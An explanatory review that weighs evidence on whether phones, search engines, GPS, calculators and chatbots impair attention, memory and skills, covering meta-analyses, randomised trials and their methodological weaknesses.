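In a second experiment with 275 students, some switched their phones off. Phone location again affected working memory, but switching the phone off made no difference, so waiting for messages was probably not the cause. Location did not affect performance on a test of sustained attention. The effect on working memory was clearest among students who said they depended heavily on their phones, and was not significant among the least dependent.

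The instructions given to the desk group could have contributed to these results. Students in this group left most of their belongings outside but brought in their phones, which the researchers said they would need for a later study. Expecting to use a phone soon might itself be distracting.

Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated the second experiment with the same tests and combinations of phone location and power. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results. The phone's location made no difference to performance on either test.

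Small studies have continued to produce conflicting results. In *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance*, Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg (2023) gave 42 students a version of the d2 attention test at home over video calls. Students with a switched-off phone on the desk did worse than those who had left theirs outside the room. But each group had only 21 people, so a few unusually good or bad scores could have produced much of the difference.

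Three meta-analyses have estimated how the mere presence of a smartphone affects cognitive performance. *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (Böttger, Poschik and Zierer, 2023) found a small negative effect overall. *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?* (Parry, 2024) calculated separate averages for different abilities and found a significant effect only on working memory. *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* (Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, 2024) found almost no effect. *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition* (le Roux, Parry and Feldman, 2025) compares the three and gives some of Parry's figures. The effect sizes in the table are *d* or *g* (a version of *d* corrected for small samples), and a negative number means that people did worse with a phone present.

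| Meta-analysis | Evidence | All abilities | Memory | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böttger and colleagues | 22 studies, 43 effects | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.07, not significant |
| Parry | 27 studies, 56 effects | No overall average | −0.20 (working memory) | −0.14, not significant (sustained attention) |
| Hartanto and colleagues | 33 studies, 166 effects | −0.02, not significant | −0.13 (operation span only) | No separate average |

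The disagreement arises partly because the researchers included different studies. Böttger and colleagues combined studies in which people used their phones with studies in which the phones merely lay nearby. Using a phone is plainly distracting, so including the first group could make the average more negative. They also found that results varied widely by region, from −0.39 in Asian studies to −0.03 in North American ones, but had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

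Hartanto and colleagues included only studies of mere presence but combined a much wider range of tests, including spelling, sentence comprehension and a gambling task. If a silent phone affects only working memory, averaging in these other tests would hide the effect. When they looked at operation span alone, they found a significant effect of −0.13.

That result may be partly due to publication bias. The smaller operation span studies tended to show larger effects, which can happen when small studies with null results go unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect to −0.04, which was no longer significant. Hartanto and colleagues also found no sign that phones did more harm on tests that demanded more mental control or among people who depended more on their phones, although the brain drain theory predicts both.

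The three meta-analyses disagree less than their headline results suggest. All three found a small negative effect on memory before any correction for bias, and the two that examined attention separately found no significant effect on it. Ward told Scientific American that Parry's findings support the idea that phones interfere with working memory more than with sustained attention. Even the effect on working memory may be mostly publication bias.

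More small studies will not resolve this. According to le Roux and colleagues, Parry found that studies in this area typically had a 5% to 20% chance of detecting effects as small as those in the meta-analysis. Even Ward's first experiment, with about 170 people in each group, had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 between two groups.

The effect, if real, is temporary. Students could avoid it by leaving their phones in another room, so it would not explain why someone like Carr might struggle to read a book in a quiet room.

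### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people lose constant access to the internet. In the study, 467 iPhone owners in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, agreed to let an app block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer.

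The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to start immediately and the rest to wait two weeks. Everyone was due to take a five-minute test of sustained attention at the start, after two weeks and after four. The test shows people a series of pictures, and they have to press a key for cities, which appear 90% of the time, but not for mountains. The score reflects how accurately they respond to cities and hold back for mountains.

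| Group | Measure | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked first | Daily phone use | 314 min | 161 min | 265 min |
| Blocked first | Attention score | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Waited first | Daily phone use | 336 min | 322 min | 190 min |
| Waited first | Attention score | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Each group's attention improved during its own two weeks without mobile internet. The waiting group did not improve between its first and second tests, so practice probably does not explain the gains. Across both groups the improvement was *dz* = 0.23, and 58.5% of people scored higher after the two weeks than before. The standard errors for the first group imply an ordinary *d* of about 0.2, which is small by convention. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to being ten years younger, which also indicates how slowly scores on this test decline with age.

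Of the 467 people who had agreed to block mobile internet on their phones, only 266 set up the block, and only 119 kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis included people whether or not they had complied, which avoids comparing unusually determined people with everyone else. Among those who complied, the effect on attention was 0.26, barely larger than the 0.23 in the main analysis. This is surprising if the block itself caused the improvement. Castelo and colleagues suggest that merely reducing mobile internet use may be enough. Alternatively, some of the benefit may have come from taking part in the study.

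Many people also dropped out, and only 244, just over half of those who signed up, had valid attention scores from all three tests. People left both groups at similar rates, so dropout probably does not explain the difference between them. But those who completed the study started with better sustained attention than those who dropped out, so the results may not apply to people who find it hardest to concentrate, who might have the most to gain.

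A more serious problem is that the volunteers knew the study was about how smartphones affect well-being, and 83% were fairly or strongly motivated to use their phones less. The study had no placebo, such as an app that blocked something unimportant but that participants believed would help them.

Expectations seem to have affected some of the results. During its first two weeks, the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention (*dz* = 0.30), although its members had not yet blocked mobile internet and their test scores had not improved. This is a good reason to trust the attention test more than self-reports, and to be cautious about the notification trials, which relied on them. Expectations could also affect test scores, because someone who has just given up mobile internet for two weeks may try harder to show that it was worthwhile.

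It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. After access returned, the first group's average score fell from 2.91 to 2.85, a change small enough to be due to chance. The score was still above the original 2.75, but the article's main text includes no test of whether that difference was reliable. The group was also still using its phones about 50 minutes less per day than at the start, so even a real improvement might have disappeared once people fully resumed their old habits.

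This trial seems to be evidence that phone use reduces attentional capacity, which the test aims to measure. But if two weeks are enough to improve scores, any harm phones had done to these adults' attention was at least partly reversible. This fits better with Mark's view that people can recover their concentration than with the idea that years of smartphone use have permanently damaged it.

The block may have improved scores by removing distractions during the five-minute test, changing how people allocated their attention but not their capacity for it. People took the test online, probably with their phones nearby, and a phone without internet access has fewer alerts and temptations. The first group's fairly high score after access returned is slight evidence against this explanation. Researchers could check by putting everyone's phone in another room during the test. Castelo and colleagues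 also examined other explanations, including more sleep and more time offline. These helped explain why people felt better, but not why their attention changed.

### Media multitasking and short videos

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of years of heavy use by comparing heavy users with light ones. The best-known comparison concerns media multitasking, or using several media at once or switching quickly between them. Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009) used a questionnaire to identify students who did this unusually often or rarely. In one test, the students looked for a change in the position of red rectangles while ignoring blue ones. Extra blue rectangles disrupted the heavy multitaskers but not the light ones. Heavy multitaskers were also slower at switching between two tasks, even though they presumably had more practice at it.

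The study compared only about twenty students of each kind, and later results have been less consistent. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017) ran two replication studies, in which only five of 14 tests showed significantly greater distractibility among heavier multitaskers. They also pooled the existing research and found an average difference of about *d* = 0.17, which was no longer significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. *“Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers” Ten Years On* (Parry and le Roux, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 118 assessments of the association.

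Short videos, such as those on TikTok, combine rapid switching with an endless feed. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) pooled 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more tended to have poorer attention (average correlation about −0.38) and poorer impulse control (about −0.41).

A correlation of −0.38 is roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.8, about four times the improvement in Castelo's trial. Long-term use could harm attention far more than two weeks without mobile internet improves it. But the correlation could also be large because it includes much more than the effect of the videos. Many questionnaires on short-video use ask whether people feel addicted or struggle to stop. People with poor self-control will tend to answer yes and to do badly on measures of attention.

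Reverse causation and confounding are also possible, even in large studies. Teenagers with ADHD may watch more videos because they find homework unbearable, and loneliness could make people both watch more and concentrate less.

The same problem applies to media multitasking, since easily distracted people may be more likely to keep several screens open. To find out how feeds affect attention, researchers could randomly assign some people to block only short-video apps for several months. They would then need to test everyone's attention with their phones out of reach, and test it again after people regained access to the apps.

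### School phone bans

Many governments have acted without waiting for such studies. France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, and le Roux and colleagues list Spain, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands among the countries that have adopted or are adopting restrictions.

The best experimental evidence on attainment comes from universities and colleges. Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at ten institutions in India, some of whom had to hand in their phones during class. Those students' grades improved by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, and by more among lower-performing and first-year students. The effect is small, but it is close to the Center for Global Development's median of 0.10 for education programmes, and collecting phones is cheap.

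The evidence from schools is less direct. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a phone ban in a large Florida school district by comparing schools where pupils had used their phones a lot beforehand with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black pupils. Test scores improved in the second year. Pupils also had fewer unexcused absences, which may account for much of the improvement in scores.

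Classroom experiments give little reason to think that phone bans work by preventing brain drain. Le Roux and colleagues tested 195 boys at a South African high school on 20 visual puzzles. Boys with silenced phones on their desks solved an average of 12.95, compared with 12.38 for those with phones in their schoolbags. Ward's theory predicts the opposite, although the difference was not significant after adjusting for differences between classes.

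Some researchers worry that taking phones away could itself make pupils anxious. *Cellphone separation modulates the effects of working memory load* cites evidence that this kind of anxiety can impair working memory. In a second experiment, le Roux and colleagues tested 115 girls, 25 of whom put their phones in sealed envelopes on the teacher's desk. Those 25 did not report more anxiety than the others and did slightly better on the puzzles, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion.

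A ban more plausibly helps by stopping pupils from using their phones when they should be listening. *Digital distraction and adolescent development* describes a study in which college students who went online for unrelated reasons during lectures got lower exam marks. Weaker or less interested students may go online more, so this study alone cannot show that browsing lowered marks. The Indian trial is more convincing because chance determined who gave up their phones.

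*Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* suggests that switching off notifications might work better than a ban and be easier to introduce. This is reasonable if interruptions matter more than total screen time. But the paper's experiment could not show how much switching off notifications would help, because each reading test lasted only seven minutes and few notifications arrived. Switching them off would also do little for pupils who check their phones without an alert.

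After a school bans phones, pupils might get better grades just because they listen to the teacher instead of reading messages, so better grades would not show that their attentional capacity had increased. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to test pupils from schools with and without bans under the same conditions, with no phones in the room.

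## Do memory and skill fade when a tool does the work?

Phones mostly harm performance by interrupting people. Search engines, satellite navigation and calculators raise a different worry because they do part of the mental work. People who rely on such a tool might forget the particular facts or streets it handled, or they might gradually get worse at remembering, navigating or calculating in general. Experiments have found that people forget these particulars fairly often, though not always. The evidence for a general decline is much weaker, and most research on school calculators counts against it.

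### The "Google effect" on memory

The best-known research on search engines is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), which reports four experiments by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, the psychologist who developed the theory of transactive memory.

In the first experiment, Sparrow and colleagues tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered easy or difficult trivia questions, then took a version of the Stroop test in which they named the colour of words such as "Google" and "table" while holding a six-digit number in mind. Computer-related words slowed them down more after difficult questions, so the researchers inferred that the students were already thinking of the internet.

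In the second experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half of them believed that the computer would save what they typed, and half believed that it would erase everything. They then wrote down as many statements as they could remember. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled about 12 of them (31%), compared with about 9 (22%) for those who expected them to be saved. Telling people to try to remember the statements made no significant difference.

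The last two experiments involved 62 students at Columbia University. In the third, students were told after each statement that the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it in a particular folder. They later read a list in which some statements had changed slightly, and they were best at judging whether a statement had changed when they thought the computer had erased it. In the fourth, the computer put every statement into one of six folders with names such as "Facts" and "Items". Students remembered the right folder for 49% of the statements but recalled only 23% of the statements themselves.

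Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people treat the computer as a partner in a transactive memory, remembering where information is stored instead of the information itself. The fourth experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. There were six folders, so someone who only guessed would be right about 17% of the time, whereas hardly anyone could guess a forgotten fact about ostriches. The students also had a prompt when naming a folder but not when recalling the statements.

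None of the experiments measured the effects of using the internet, either. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out at the time that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. If so, people have experienced the "Google effect" since they began to write things down.

### What failed to replicate

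The failures to replicate the Google effect concern only the first experiment in the 2011 paper. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including that one. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, they found no significant effect in their first round of data (*p* = 0.26) or when they added a second round (*p* = 0.45). The entry lists the whole 2011 paper under the outcome "failed", so a reader could assume that the memory result had failed too.

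Sparrow objected that Camerer and colleagues had changed the experiment. They showed each word several times, and they asked people to memorise one number for a whole block of words instead of a new number for each word. They also reused the computer words from the original 2006 experiment, some of which had become dated.

Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, ran a new experiment in German with these objections in mind. It used up-to-date words such as "Spotify", showed each word once, and gave people a new number every time. After difficult questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of an internet word and 825 for other words, so internet words did not slow them down on average. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if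 there was one.

Hesselmann also found problems in the original report. It is unclear whether 46 or 69 students took part, or why the main analysis used only four of the words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike). Each student saw each of these words only once after easy questions and once after hard ones, so a single slow key press could affect the results a good deal. The first experiment therefore gives little reason to think that hard questions automatically bring the internet to mind. But its failure does not settle whether people remember less of what they expect a computer to save.

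Fewer researchers have tested the memory result directly, and their findings mostly support it. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, gave 20 American middle-school pupils 30 trivia statements, half labelled "Will Be Saved" and half "Will Be Erased". On average, the pupils recalled just under four of the 15 erased statements (24% to 26%, depending on whether they were told to remember them) and about two of the 15 saved ones (13% to 15%). The study was very small, and its differences were significant only because Nagam used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction.

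The pupils also saw both kinds of statement, so they could sensibly have spent their ten minutes on the ones they would not see again. This cannot explain Sparrow's result, because each person in her second experiment expected the same thing to happen to every statement.

In a second test, with 22 pupils, Nagam gave prompts for the statements as well as the folders. The pupils recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the folders, not a significant difference. Sparrow and colleagues' finding that people remember "where" better than "what" may therefore have depended heavily on how they asked the questions.

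Better evidence comes from two further experiments in which people first practised saving files. When they learned that saving worked reliably, they remembered deleted statements better than saved ones, and in the second experiment this held across ten different topics. When they learned that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. The theory of transactive memory predicts this, because Anna stops remembering the insurance dates only if she trusts Ben to know them.

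The memory result is therefore probably real, but it comes from people typing trivia for a few minutes. People who expect to see something again remember less of it, which does not mean their memory has become worse.

### Searching and learning

Looking something up is also different from typing a fact that is already on the screen. In *Information without knowledge* (2021), Matthew Fisher, Adam Smiley and Tito Grillo asked people to study for a quiz. Some searched online for the material, while others were given the same material, which isolated the effect of searching. Across five experiments, those who had searched did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had learned the material.

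Someone who misjudges their knowledge in this way may stop studying too soon. Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had already found a similar illusion in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). Some people looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, and others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, and the searchers rated themselves more highly.

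In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), Adrian Ward, who led the research on "brain drain", reported that people who answered general knowledge questions with Google's help became more confident in their own memory and predicted that they would do better on a later quiz without help. Thamus expected writing to produce a similar false wisdom, but Ward tested for it by comparing people who had the tool with people who did not.

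The psychologist Benjamin Storm thinks these effects might build up, because people who get used to Google retrieve information from their own memory less often and so miss "an important learning experience" (UC Santa Cruz, 2018). Recalling a fact strengthens the memory of it, and Storm argues that it also helps people build schemas, the mental structures that organise what they know. For example, a medical student who looks up every drug interaction might never notice that several of the drugs affect the same enzyme.

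It is plausible that years of searching make people's knowledge more fragmented, but experiments that last an hour cannot show this. They can show how the habit of searching begins. Storm reports on his web page that using the internet to find some information affects how much people rely on it for other information, which fits Clark's remark that offloading begets offloading.

### What people gain by saving things

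Forgetting can be useful if it makes room for something else. In 2015, Storm and Sean Stone tested this by asking students to study a list of words in one file, either save the file or close it without saving, and then study a second file. Students remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first. A second study with 48 students confirmed the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. Again, the benefit disappeared when students thought the file might not save properly.

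The memory benefit of saving the first file also disappeared when that file contained only two words, according to Scientific American. Two words are easy to keep in mind, so they would hardly have interfered with learning the second list. This suggests that saving helps by letting people stop trying to remember the first list. The benefit may not extend to older adults. In later experiments, young adults who had practised saving some of the material remembered the rest better, but older adults did not.

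*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) contains two meta-analyses. The first compares average performance with and without offloading, and it shows that people benefited more when researchers made them offload than when they could choose. One reason could be that people misjudge their own memories, like the shopper who expected to remember nine items and remembered five. Another could be that people offload less when they can choose, so the measured benefit is smaller.

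The second meta-analysis found that offloading makes people's scores more alike, especially among adults and on tasks involving prospective memory (remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at eight o'clock). One possible reason is that people with poor memories gain the most from a list or a reminder, but Richmond et al. (2024) describe the support for this idea as mixed. Scores would also become more alike if a list made the task so easy that nearly everyone got full marks.

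People get these benefits only while they have the aid. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025) reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

Part of the explanation is that people who store information outside their heads tend not to memorize it (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025, *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*). *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a copying task. People reproduced an arrangement of pictures and could either keep looking back at the original or hold more of it in mind. Those who looked back more worked faster but remembered less afterwards. When people didn't know that a memory test was coming, those forced to look back as much as possible remembered less than those who could choose. The results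 were less clear when people did know, so trying to remember may offset some of the loss.

All of this concerns memory for particular material. A person could forget a hundred saved facts and still memorise the next hundred. Losing the ability itself, or never learning good ways to remember, would be more serious. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, describes research suggesting that reminders help people carry out their plans but may give them less chance to learn to remember without help. Navigation is an easier area in which to study whether an ability fades over years, because many drivers have used satellite directions for a long time and researchers can test them without any.

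### Fifty drivers in a virtual maze

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. The drivers answered detailed questions about their lifetime GPS use, then had to find objects in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks.

People can learn such a maze in two ways. They can remember where things are in relation to each other, for example that an object is down the path slightly to the right of the pyramids, or they can learn a response to a cue, such as turning left on seeing the pyramids. Following GPS directions is more like the second. In one maze, drivers learned to choose between pairs of neighbouring paths, and the researchers then rearranged the pairs. A path that had been on the left might now be on the right, so drivers would choose wrongly if they had learned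 only "go left" rather than the layout.

Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience did worse on the first of these rearranged trials (*r* = −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks in it (−0.26), but they did not take longer to learn either maze. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS experience accounts for about 5% of the variation in drivers' scores.

The paper reports 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze scores in the full group. Nine were significant, where one or two would be expected by chance. But several of the scores measure much the same thing, so these are not nine independent findings.

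Three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back for another test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second rearranged trial (*r* = −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). Both correlations are large, and they adjust for how well each driver did on the first test. But the confidence interval for the rearranged trial runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or very weak. The follow-up had not been planned, and most of the original drivers had moved away or could not be reached. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions and call for a larger study.

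They also did not scan anyone's brain, so the study cannot show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Solving their mazes does depend partly on the hippocampus.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

Another explanation is that people who get lost easily rely on GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely because drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction had almost no relationship with their lifetime hours of GPS use (*r* = 0.07). If poor navigators were using GPS to compensate, they argue, heavy users should have rated themselves worse. The ratings also did not fall among those who used GPS more over the three years.

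This argument works only if people know how good their sense of direction is, and these drivers apparently did not. In one maze, their self-ratings were unrelated to any of their scores. In the other, drivers who rated themselves higher learned faster but did slightly worse on the rearranged trials. So a poor navigator could have bought a GPS device because of wrong turns without rating their sense of direction as poor. The drivers who *felt* most dependent on GPS did rate themselves much lower (−0.58).

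A larger study, *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in a survey of 249 young adults, mostly students. Those who felt more dependent on GPS tended to report a poorer sense of direction (*r* = −0.56). Sixty-one of them also learned the layout of a virtual campus, then pointed towards buildings they could not see and placed the buildings on a map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS tended to do worse (*r* = −0.34).

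If GPS weakens navigation skills by taking away practice, people who often follow turn-by-turn directions should navigate worst, because these directions take away the most practice. The correlation between using such directions and performance on the campus test was −0.23, which was not significant. With only 61 people, this result is too uncertain to be strong evidence against the idea. But feeling dependent on GPS is not the same as using it a lot, and people who are bad at finding their way have good reason to feel dependent on it.

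Topete and colleagues say their study cannot show which came first, and suggest that both explanations could be true. People who lack confidence may use GPS more, get less practice, and become even less confident. This resembles Eliav's delegation feedback loop, and in both cases nobody has followed enough people for long enough to show the whole loop.

### What the navigation experiments add

Researchers can avoid the problem by running experiments in which they decide who uses GPS. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies, 11 of which were experiments. Most of these tested people while they were using GPS or just after they had learned a place with it.

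| Ability | What it means | Average correlation with GPS use |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | Remembering the layout of a place, for example by drawing a map | −0.18 |
| Sense of direction | People's ratings of their own ability | −0.25 |
| Wayfinding | Getting to the destination | 0.07, not significant |

The averages combine experiments with surveys, and the survey results were more consistently negative. Of six experiments on how well people learned about a place, two found that GPS users learned less than people who used other aids or none, two found no difference, and two found that GPS users did better on at least one measure. In one of the last two, people could still use GPS during the test. The common claim that people learn less about a route when a device guides them is reasonable, but the experiments do not all support it.

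GPS usually helped people reach their destination. In six of the eight experiments that tested people while they used it, they did better than people with other aids or none. In one of the exceptions, a 2008 experiment, people on foot stopped more often and walked further with GPS than with a paper map, perhaps because the screens were small and the technology unfamiliar.

Only one of the experiments looked for a lasting effect. People wore augmented-reality glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months, and their ability to find their way did not change significantly. This is the most direct test of whether using GPS weakens that ability, but it covered only about 40 hours of use, and Miola and colleagues rated it as having a high risk of bias. They rated the risk as moderate or high in 16 of the 23 studies.

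Years of GPS use may weaken people's navigation skills, and the Montreal results justify further study. But the evidence so far fits at least as well with the idea that poor navigators choose to use GPS more.

### Calculators in school

Researchers have better evidence about calculators, because schools could give them to some classes and not others. Teachers and parents worried that children who used calculators would never learn arithmetic, a risk that Riva and colleagues call never-skilling.

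Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 research reports on calculators in American schools. In nearly every grade, average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and some improved them. They also had better attitudes to mathematics. But in grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

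Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 later studies and found that the effect of using calculators in lessons depended on whether pupils could also use them in tests. If they could, their computation and problem-solving improved. If they couldn't, the results were mixed, but calculators had not hindered the development of their skills.

It is not surprising that pupils improved on tests that allowed calculators, since the calculator did some of the work. Tests without calculators are a better measure of the pupils' own skill. If calculators caused never-skilling, pupils who had used them would do clearly worse on these tests, but on the whole they did not.

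The pupils in Hembree and Dessart's review used calculators alongside traditional lessons, so they were still practising by hand. The results therefore don't show that a child could learn arithmetic using only a calculator. The calculator may have replaced some tedious repetition and left more time for deciding which calculation a problem needed.

The grade 4 result fits the distinction between offloading a task and offloading practice. Many American children of that age are practising long multiplication and division, so pressing a button could replace the steps they are supposed to be learning. But the result is one exception among many year groups, and Ellington's review did not confirm that calculators cause harm, so it would be unwise to base a rule about nine-year-olds on it alone.

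### Timing, practice and losing the tool

Search engines, GPS and calculators tend to help people while they use them, but can leave people knowing less about whatever the tool handled. The risk of losing a skill seems to depend on when people start using the tool, how much they still practise without it, and how often they have to manage on their own.

| | Saved files and search | Satellite navigation | Calculators in school |
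|---|---|---|---|
| Work the tool takes over | Storing and finding facts | Choosing turns and keeping track of position | Carrying out arithmetic |
| Stage of learning | Usually tested on people who can already memorise and study | Before or after people learn to find their way | While pupils are learning arithmetic |
| Practice without the tool | Recalling facts in conversation, exams and work | Mostly on familiar routes | Lessons and exercises by hand |
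| When people lack the tool | Exams, or when notes go missing | When a device or signal fails | Tests that ban calculators |
| Evidence of a lasting loss of skill | Almost none, because experiments are short | Weak and mostly correlational | Little, with a possible exception at nine or ten |

Timing alone does not explain the results. Pupils start using calculators while they are still learning, when the risk should be greatest, but they show little sign of harm, probably because schools still make them practise by hand. Nobody requires drivers to practise navigating without GPS. Topete and colleagues suggest that adopting GPS at or before the age of learning to drive may do more harm than adopting it later, but they did not test this.

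Drivers who use GPS may still practice finding their own way more than critics assume. People surveyed by Topete and colleagues said they used GPS less on journeys they knew well, and most often used it to check traffic and arrival times. Even a driver who knows a city perfectly can't know about an accident that happened five minutes ago. But driving a familiar route doesn't give people practice at learning a new one, and they rely on GPS most in new places.

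People also have a reason to keep a skill when they might lose the tool. A pupil who will face a test without a calculator has to learn the method. Similarly, people in Sparrow's second experiment remembered more statements when they expected the computer to erase them. A driver whose phone has worked every day for ten years has much less reason to notice the route. For most drivers, ignoring it is sensible, since a dead battery usually just makes them late.

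Sometimes relying on a tool has much more serious consequences. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally find their way by the wind, snowdrifts and stars. Dahmani and Bohbot note that the most direct GPS route is rarely the best one there, because the device does not account for safety. If the device fails, a traveller who never learned the traditional methods could die.

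## What remains when generative AI is taken away?

Researchers tested how calculators affected arithmetic by giving pupils tests without them. Some studies of generative AI use a similar method, in which people practise a task with a chatbot and then everyone does similar work without it. Unaided performance fell in some of these experiments and rose in others. Many of the experiments tested people within an hour of using AI, so they show more about a single session than about years of use.

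### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which started with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while the control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and get the right one at once. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three problems, so everyone did those alone.

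Participants could skip a problem without penalty. Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence, meaning continuing to work on a difficult problem.

While they had AI, people in the AI group solved more problems than the controls and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, after losing access to AI, they solved 57%, compared with 74% for the controls (*d* = −0.45), and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

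However, how the researchers excluded people may have exaggerated the difference. To leave out anyone who could not do basic fractions, they dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 26% of the controls and only 3% of the AI group.

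A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 20 cannot do fractions and solve none of the final problems, while the other 80 solve 75% of them. If AI has no effect, both groups average 60%. Removing those 20 people from the control group alone raises its average to 75%, which creates a gap of 15 points.

The second trial corrected this. Its 667 participants first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost something from the screen before the test.

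This time, former AI users solved 71% of the final problems and controls solved 77% (*d* = −0.20). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the rates were 78% and 85%. Former AI users skipped 10% of the final problems and controls skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better of the two fraction trials therefore supports a small loss in performance, but gives only weak evidence that people became less persistent.

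The third trial produced clearer evidence on persistence. In it, 201 people read pairs of short texts and answered questions such as how the writer of one would respond to the other. They did five questions with or without AI, then got three more to do alone. On those three, people who had used AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for controls (*d* = −0.42), and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Liu and colleagues counted an answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

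These results do not show that 15 minutes with a chatbot damages people's ability to reason. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in all three trials the extra skipping by chatbot users was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. Up to about half of that gap could therefore come from people who did not try. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and someone who has just been given a dozen answers may see little point in working out the next one alone.

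The controls had also had more practice. In both fraction trials, one of the three final problems had appeared earlier, when the controls had to work it out themselves. AI users may have done worse on it because they had practised less that day, rather than because they had lost anything they knew before.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that unaided work takes too long, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Either process could reinforce itself, like the delegation feedback loop Eliav proposed. The trials did not test these explanations and ended too soon to show whether the effects would build up or disappear by the next morning.

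### Asking for answers or hints

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Controls | 277 | 77% | 7% |

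People who asked for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces practice. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with.

The table contains a sign of this. People who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the problems, while the controls, who also worked without its help, solved only 77%. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have made anyone better at fractions. More probably, able or determined people were more likely to ignore it, which left a weaker group using it. The groups had performed similarly on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems are a poor test of who will give up on a hard one. Liu and colleagues also warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

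Researchers can solve this problem by deciding which kind of help each person gets. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Some students practised mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, while others used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions. Riva and colleagues report that students with the ordinary version got 48% better grades in practice but did 17% worse than controls in a later exam without AI. These differences are relative, so if the controls had averaged 60 marks, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

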